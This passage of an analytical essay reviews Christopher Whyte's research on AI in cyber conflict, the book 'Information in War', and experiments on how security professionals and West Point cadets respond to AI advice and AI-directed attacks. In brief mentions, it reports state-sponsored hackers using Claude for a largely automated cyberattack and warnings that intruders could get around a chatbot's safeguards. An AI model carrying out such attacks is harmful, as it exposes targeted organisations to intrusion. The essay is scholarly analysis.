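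Whyte's prediction that skill would move from the hacker to the algorithm has also come true, though in a different form. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for what The Cipher Brief describes as a largely automated cyberattack. Anthropic said people still chose the targets. In 2020 Whyte had mostly imagined malicious software with learning built into it, and described the AI of the day as "narrow" (limited to particular tasks). These hackers instead used a general-purpose model that anyone could subscribe to.

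He was only partly right about defence. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, but according to Campus Technology's *AI Shifts Cybersecurity Focus from Finding Flaws to Fixing Them* (2026), the difficulty now is fixing them before attackers exploit them. "Premature" was a reasonable judgement in 2021 but is harder to justify in late 2026. The attack methods may be familiar, but defenders have had to reorganise their work around fixing flaws rather than finding them.

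The evidence that AI systems are targets is weaker. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports researchers' warning that intruders could change a chatbot's answers, get around its safeguards and use it to spread misinformation. The warning supports Whyte's view that AI systems are worth attacking, but it is much weaker evidence than a known government campaign would be. The flash crash between rival states' AI systems remains hypothetical.

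### Safety and regulation

The Middlebury Institute lists AI safety and misuse among Whyte's interests, but he has said little publicly about regulation. In his fullest statement, in the 2021 interview, he said that international cooperation could "absolutely" improve the development of AI, and that governments had a chance to do things they had overlooked or ignored with the internet. He thought countries had often adopted cybersecurity norms simply to line up with their political allies. He wanted cooperation on AI to have a mainly technical basis and to include as many countries as possible, so that if their systems later diverged, they would at least understand how.

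He was not confident they would avoid divergence. He called a "splinternet", an internet divided along political lines, "almost inevitable", and expected AI regulation to become part of the competition between blocs. That expectation is in tension with his proposal, since governments that use regulation to compete have little reason to agree on a neutral technical standard. On safety in the narrower sense, the 2020 article recommends keeping people involved at critical points, partly because an organisation can't always tell whether someone has poisoned its systems.

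### *Information in War*

In the book *Information in War* (2022), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo argue that new information technology changes warfare only where institutions take it up. The VCU Wilder School summarises the problem as AI and other information technologies lacking institutional support and "champions", people who can explain how an invention would allow a new way of fighting.

Co-author Jensen teaches at the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting and is an officer in the US Army Reserve. He also directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to its *Book Launch* (2023). The other co-author, Cuomo, is a Marine lieutenant colonel who served in Iraq and Afghanistan and represented the Marine Corps on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Heather Venable's AU Press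 review, *Information in War*, the project began in 2015, when senior officers asked Cuomo to examine new military AI programmes and say how they would change warfare. Jensen and Whyte joined later.

The central idea is the "battle network", the arrangement of sensors, people and communications that turns scattered information into decisions about where to send scarce forces. To explain why some armed forces build one and others don't, the book borrows from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, though it uses the terms loosely:

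- **Channel capacity** is how much information can move through an organisation. Open structures let it circulate, while closed ones, including old software and the offices that maintain it, hold it back.
- **Source coding** is whether people have a mental framework for understanding the new technology. The authors speak of high "resonance" when an invention fits ideas about how to fight.

An invention with high resonance can still fail in a closed organisation. One with low resonance is more likely to fail, because officers may also be unwilling to change their ideas about fighting. The book applies this argument to radar, the computerised air defence of North America, the "revolution in military affairs" (precision weapons and networked forces), and the Predator drone. It ends with four scenarios for AI in the US military by 2040.

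### The case of British radar

The longest case, on radar, covers 1902 to 1941. Jensen and colleagues ask why Britain built a battle network around radar when France and the United States did not.

In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that the Royal Air Force (RAF) could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected, but fighter pilots also needed to know where to fly. In 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, officers and scientists at the Biggin Hill airfield began to practise guiding fighters towards approaching aircraft using a stream of position reports.

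The wartime system grew out of this work. Coastal radar stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff reconciled conflicting reports. Volunteers with binoculars tracked the aircraft once they crossed the coast. Staff in operations rooms plotted everything on large map tables, and controllers directed the fighters by radio. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but no comparable national system for directing fighters with it.

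According to the book, flexible institutions gave a small, close group of officers and scientists room to pursue a shared idea of air defence. Hugh Dowding fits the role of champion. He was responsible for the RAF's research when the experiments began and took over Fighter Command in 1936.

American forces in Hawaii had working radar in 1941 but no working network to act on its reports. On 7 December an Army radar crew detected a large formation of aircraft and reported it. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due that morning, and nobody raised the alarm before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor.

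The book's distinction between open organisations and obstructive old ones fits British history less well. Britain had already built an air defence network of observers, telephones and plotting tables during the First World War, and radar succeeded partly because the RAF could feed it into a system of that kind. An old structure can evidently help or hinder an invention, depending on whether the two fit.

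### Reception

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, reviewed the book in *Foreign Affairs*. He called it "thought-provoking" and wrote that it is less about the promise of military AI than about why "that promise may not be realized".

Venable's review for AU Press is more critical. She liked the radar case but thought the explanation of the technology sometimes obscured the people involved. The computerised air defence system, SAGE, gets only about 12 pages, against 43 for radar. She thought the authors' claim there, that the US Air Force was open to new ideas because it was a new service, lacked convincing evidence. She also found the theory unclear in places and noted that about 40% of the sources for the Predator chapter come from a single book.

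Her most serious criticism is that hardly anyone would argue against the conclusion that military AI will do best where varied groups of soldiers and civilians can experiment and challenge accepted ideas. The SAGE chapter suggests a related weakness. If the main evidence that an organisation was open is that it innovated, openness can't explain the innovation. A stronger test would measure openness beforehand and include open organisations that failed.

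### The fellowship project and the speed of AI

Whyte's 2026–27 project for the US Air Force Academy returns to radar and adds early jet propulsion. According to the VCU Wilder School, he wants to know what allows an armed force to move from experimenting with a technology to building it into doctrine, training and decision-making, and why a capability spreads in some settings but not in others. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine design in 1930, but the British Air Ministry showed little interest for years, and Germany flew the first jet aircraft in 1939. The same ministry took up radar within months, so the general flexibility of British institutions can't explain both cases.

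Whyte thinks the effects of current AI models depend on the people, organisations, doctrine and data around them. In 2026 he called it "one of the biggest misconceptions" that these effects follow naturally from the technology once a model is capable enough.

But radar may be a poor guide to AI. Britain had to build towers, connect them by telephone and train large numbers of staff. An AI model arrives over existing networks, and people can instruct it in ordinary language. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives another reason to expect rapid change in Whyte's field: cyber conflict is already digital, and developers can quickly use results from it to improve their models, so AI's effects there may be among the earliest and largest. A capable model might also do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects an army's old databases.

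Whyte gave a partial answer in 2026, when he counted how quickly organisations can turn capable models into "reliable practice" among the most important questions. He doesn't claim that adoption must be slow. The difficulty of fixing software flaws supports his emphasis on organisations. AI can find a flaw in minutes, but somebody still has to write and test the repair, and thousands of organisations may have to install it. Attackers have far less to coordinate, since a small group breaking into a network has no doctrine to rewrite and needs nobody's approval. The hackers who used Claude did not have to wait for an institution to change. If Whyte is right about organisations, attackers should often benefit from AI sooner than defenders do, even if, as he argued in 2020, the technology itself favours neither.

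## Experiments on how security professionals decide when AI is involved

Organisations are often slow to adopt AI, but their staff may have to deal with it at short notice. Whyte has run experiments on two such situations, one in which people's own software advises them during a crisis and another in which an enemy uses AI against them. Officials may ignore good advice if they distrust their own system, or freeze if they fear an enemy's.

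### Advice from AI, with and without a human

Whyte (2023), in *Learning to trust Skynet*, reported two experiments on AI in decisions about cyber conflict. The AI seems to have been on the participants' own side. Governments increasingly use AI to automate defence and intelligence work, and Whyte wanted to know how senior decision-makers would regard the information it provided.

Participants with technical expertise were better at judging whether information was useful and credible. Whyte takes this as evidence that training can overcome bias. But when participants thought a human was involved as well as the AI, their expertise helped them less, and they were more willing to act on less information.

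Suppose an AI system reports that a foreign intruder is inside a power company's network. An expert who gets the report directly from the software may ask what data it used and how often it raises false alarms. If the report has an analyst's name on it, the expert may assume that the analyst has already asked these questions, even if the analyst only clicked "approve".

This is awkward for governments that promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person can check or stop what an AI system does, because the promise may make people later in the decision process less careful. Whyte finds the result worrying because effective human oversight is hard to build. But if the analyst did check the report, acting on less additional information is reasonable and saves time in a fast-moving crisis. A follow-up experiment could separate reasonable trust from carelessness by varying how much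 checking the human had done, as well as whether a human was involved.

### The "Great Machine" study

In a study published in 2025, Whyte gave the AI to the adversary. He recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals for a simulated crisis in which a foreign government was interfering in an election in their country. According to the Wilder School, each participant faced one of three versions of the threat:

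- human hackers, with no AI
- human hackers with help from "tactical" AI
- an attack that a "strategic" AI program was itself directing

Participants who faced human hackers or tactical AI generally followed their training. Those who faced strategic AI tended to doubt their training, hesitate, and ask for more intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) describes them as wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive.

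Whyte can show that the strategic AI changed these professionals' behaviour, but not that it made their decisions worse, because the scenario has no known right answer. National security organisations train people not to hesitate under uncertainty, and by that standard the professionals did perform worse. But asking for more intelligence about an attacker that nobody has met before may be sensible, and an official who waits a day before publicly accusing a foreign government of rigging an election hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

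Most participants hesitated when they faced the strategic AI, but a small group took risks, pressed ahead and made decisions that contradicted their training. This group believed AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general, while most participants thought it could boost human abilities. Whyte is more concerned about the small group than about the hesitant majority.

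The published accounts of the study disagree about where the participants came from. The Wilder School says they came from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, while Whyte says in the paper's abstract that they came from across the United States. He may have used only the American part of a larger dataset, but neither account gives a breakdown by country.

The other disagreement is about training. According to the Wilder School, experience and education influenced how people responded to AI-assisted attacks but made no difference against strategic AI. Whyte says in the abstract that the restraining effects of AI varied with participants' level of training, and that education did less to make people prudent if they expected AI to replace them. If the school's account is right, existing training fails everyone who faces a strategic AI, and security agencies need to redesign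 it. If the abstract is right, training fails mainly the small group who expect to be replaced, and agencies might do better to identify them.

### "Great Machine" thinking

Whyte calls the minority's outlook "Great Machine" thinking, a play on the "Great Man" theory of history, the discredited idea that a few exceptional leaders determine the course of events. People who think this way give that role to a single technology, which they expect to transform everything, including their own work. His example is radio. In the mid-1930s people knew that radio waves had a lot of potential, and one early idea was a death ray. Inventors tried to build one, and science fiction writers took up the idea, before scientists developed a practical use for radio waves, radar.

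Whyte thinks AI encourages this kind of thinking because it does so many different things. Some professionals conclude that the future will be completely different and have no place for them. They might be right, but Whyte's finding is about how they handle crises today, and someone who correctly predicts that AI will replace crisis managers in ten years can still handle a current crisis badly. The finding, if correct, will matter more if progress in AI persuades more professionals that they will be replaced.

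This research also fits Whyte's earlier work with Miguel Alberto Gomez on how people interpret cyber events. Gomez, then a senior researcher at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, had studied computer science in Manila and, according to E-IR, spent eight years as an information security professional before becoming an academic.

In *Unpacking strategic behavior in cyberspace*, Gomez and Whyte (2022) proposed that decision-makers rely on schemas, mental templates that people use to make sense of new situations. In war games that they ran in several countries, players drew on their country's strategic culture, its established ways of thinking about security and force, both to choose their aims and to decide how to pursue them. Scholars often explain what states do in cyberspace by how little they know about each other's operations. Gomez and Whyte found this explanation incomplete because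 cyber operations do little to shift the balance of power and are a poor way to signal resolve, so it is not obvious what even a well-informed state hopes to gain from them. They present their work as a first attempt rather than a settled result.

Gomez and Whyte also defend the method in *Cyber Wargaming*, arguing that researchers who study only what states did can learn little about how the individuals and groups involved made their decisions. They think this gap is especially serious in cyber conflict, because uncertainty brings out many cognitive biases.

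"Great Machine" thinking looks like another schema. An official who knows little about a hostile AI can fill the gap with a general belief about what AI is. But this doesn't explain why the belief led to recklessness, since someone who thinks AI is overwhelmingly powerful might just as easily give up. Perhaps the reckless participants thought that the usual rules no longer applied, or that only bold action could keep pace with a machine. Whyte's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

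Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found a partly similar pattern in a crisis war game with 580 players, which examined how cyber weapons affect nuclear stability. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous because it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. Uncertainty mostly held people back in both studies, but the overconfident players in the nuclear game trusted their own weapon, while the reckless group in Whyte's study faced someone else's AI and had little faith in the future of their own skills.

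### "Bolts from the blue"

"Bolts from the blue", published by May 2026 in a special issue of the journal *International Relations* on cyber conflict, again examines AI used by the participants themselves. According to the Wilder School, the article uses two large simulations in which military and policy professionals face a crisis and may have an unfamiliar AI system among their tools. Whyte compared three conditions: no AI, AI that supports human decisions, and AI with authority to make decisions itself.

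Participants behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when the AI was only an aid, but when it had authority they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. This is almost the same pattern as in the 2025 study, even though the AI was on the opposite side. This suggests that people react less to the presence of AI than to the absence of a human in charge. The 2023 experiments fit this interpretation, since a human presence made participants more willing to act.

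The two later papers may not be independent evidence. The Wilder School doesn't say whether either simulation in "Bolts from the blue" is the one used in the 2025 paper. If the papers share participants, their similar results come partly from the same data.

Whyte's explanation is that novel tools create several uncertainties at once, which "stack" on top of each other:

- Capability: what can the system do, and how often is it wrong?
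- Command: who is in charge of it, and who can overrule it?
- Moral responsibility: who is to blame if it causes harm?

He therefore doubts that exposure to AI alone will solve the problem. Practice may teach an officer what a system can do, but governments still have to establish, through law and doctrine, who is responsible for a mistake.

This is plausible, but Whyte gave the AI authority over several aspects of the crisis together, which makes it hard to tell which uncertainty produced the result. A stronger design would vary the three separately. Some participants would read that the system had an excellent record, some that a named commander could overrule it, and some that the law made a particular official responsible for its actions. Two versions of each fact would make eight combinations, each requiring a good number of busy professionals, which may be why nobody has run such an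 experiment.

### The survey and AI literacy

Whyte has also surveyed homeland security professionals about AI. VCU News reports that the survey was representative and found that respondents were very familiar with AI but had little measurable knowledge of what the tools were doing. In simulated attacks where the AI's role was unclear, professionals fell back on overconfidence, wishful thinking and bias. The article doesn't give the survey's sample size or questions, or cite a published paper, so the survey result is weaker evidence than the experiments.

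Whyte concludes from this that professional education "has to teach literacy, not just familiarity". He uses AI literacy to mean knowing who holds authority, where humans belong in a decision, and which data people may use for which purpose, whereas familiarity is the ability to use the tools. An emergency manager might be very good at using a chatbot to draft evacuation notices without knowing whether they may give it residents' medical records or who has to approve the notices.

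The definition is unusual because it includes almost nothing about how AI works. It matches the uncertainties in "Bolts from the blue" fairly closely, especially the one about command. But it may not help the people Whyte worries about most. Someone who believes that AI will make the whole profession obsolete may know exactly who holds authority and not think it matters. Whyte says in the 2025 paper that the "Great Machine" problem needs more sophisticated solutions than raising awareness of AI.

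Real incidents are often as unclear as those simulated attacks. In a 2026 interview, VCU News asked Whyte about claims that an AI model had hacked a company on its own. He replied, "In one important sense: Yes, it did," but added that in another sense it had only done what AI systems have done for many years. If specialists can't easily tell afterward how independently an AI acted, a duty officer will find it even harder during an attack.

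### How strong the evidence is

This is a particular problem for the 2025 study, because Whyte told participants what kind of AI they were facing. In a real attack, they would have to guess from stolen passwords, fake accounts and perhaps some unusually fast activity. Many real attacks would also fall between his categories. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 chose the targets themselves but left most of the work to the AI, so their campaign was neither clearly tactical nor clearly strategic.

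The strategic AI condition also changes more than who directs the attack. Participants may have assumed that a government with such a system was richer, more capable or more determined than one that relied on human hackers, so their hesitation could be a reaction to a stronger enemy. Whyte could test this by adding a condition with an exceptionally skilled human team and seeing whether participants hesitated as much.

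The evidence on the reckless minority is weaker than the evidence on hesitation. Whyte randomly assigned participants to one of three types of threat, so the three groups should have been fairly similar, but he could not randomly assign their beliefs about AI. People who expect AI to replace their profession may also be younger, more impulsive or unhappier in their jobs, and any of these could make them take risks. If participants reported their beliefs after the simulation, a frightening scenario could also have produced the belief.

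The group of people who expected AI to replace them is also small, which makes its results less certain. About 700 people were split across three conditions, or around 233 in each. The Wilder School doesn't say how many expected to be replaced, but if it was 10%, each condition would have about 23 of them. If about half of those 23 chose a risky option, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for a whole condition. A large difference could still show up clearly, but a few unusual people could also create one.

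Whyte calls his findings "proof" of a "Great Machine" problem, but the study only gives good reason to look for one. To test whether believing that AI will soon replace their profession makes participants reckless, he could randomly assign half of them to read a persuasive article arguing that it will, and the other half to read an article on something else, before the crisis begins.

### The West Point comparison

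Whyte's crises have no correct answers, so it helps to compare them with a task that has one. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

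Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. As in "Bolts from the blue", the AI was on the participant's own side, but it could only advise.

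These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves. The first row is from the practice rounds.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

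Some of the cadets' advantage might come from being better at recognising aircraft. The researchers therefore also used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, on the rounds in which the AI was wrong. In simplified form it is:

log(odds of following the wrong advice) = β₀ − 0.937 × (1 for a cadet, 0 otherwise) + the effects of practice score, age, sex, and background and beliefs about AI

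The coefficient means that a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than those of a similar member of the public. The predicted probabilities were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The estimate is imprecise because cadets made only 20 such errors. Its standard error of 0.371 is compatible with a reduction in the odds of about 19% to 81%.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. As an example of how distrusting a machine can also kill people, they cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

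But their figure for this kind of distrust is probably much too high. They say they looked only at rounds where the AI contradicted the participant, yet their total of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The advice was right in about half of these, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 of them as rejections. That would mean cadets rejected 89% of the correct advice, even though they got 77% of their practice answers right. The count must include many people who already had the right answer and kept it.

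The result on automation bias is more reliable, and it supports Whyte's finding that professionals can handle AI fairly normally when it is only an aid. Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). They paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was and 4.6% when it was not. Whyte's experts showed the same kind of judgement in 2023. The experiment doesn't test his warning about a human in the loop, because the advice came from an AI or a person, never from both together.

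It is less clear that military education explains the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, and the survey of the public dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap doesn't matter because the task needs no knowledge of technology, but the public's experience of AI advice changed a great deal in those years.

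Only 33 of the study's 236 cadets (14%) answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, although West Point teaches all of them about the technology. This is consistent with Whyte's survey. However, in a model that controlled for the other factors, a participant's combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Knowing more about AI may therefore not be what protected the cadets.

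Whyte could reply that the score did not measure literacy as he defines it, because the researchers did not ask about authority or the proper use of data. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning professionals to a course in AI literacy or a course in using the tools, then putting both groups through the same crisis.
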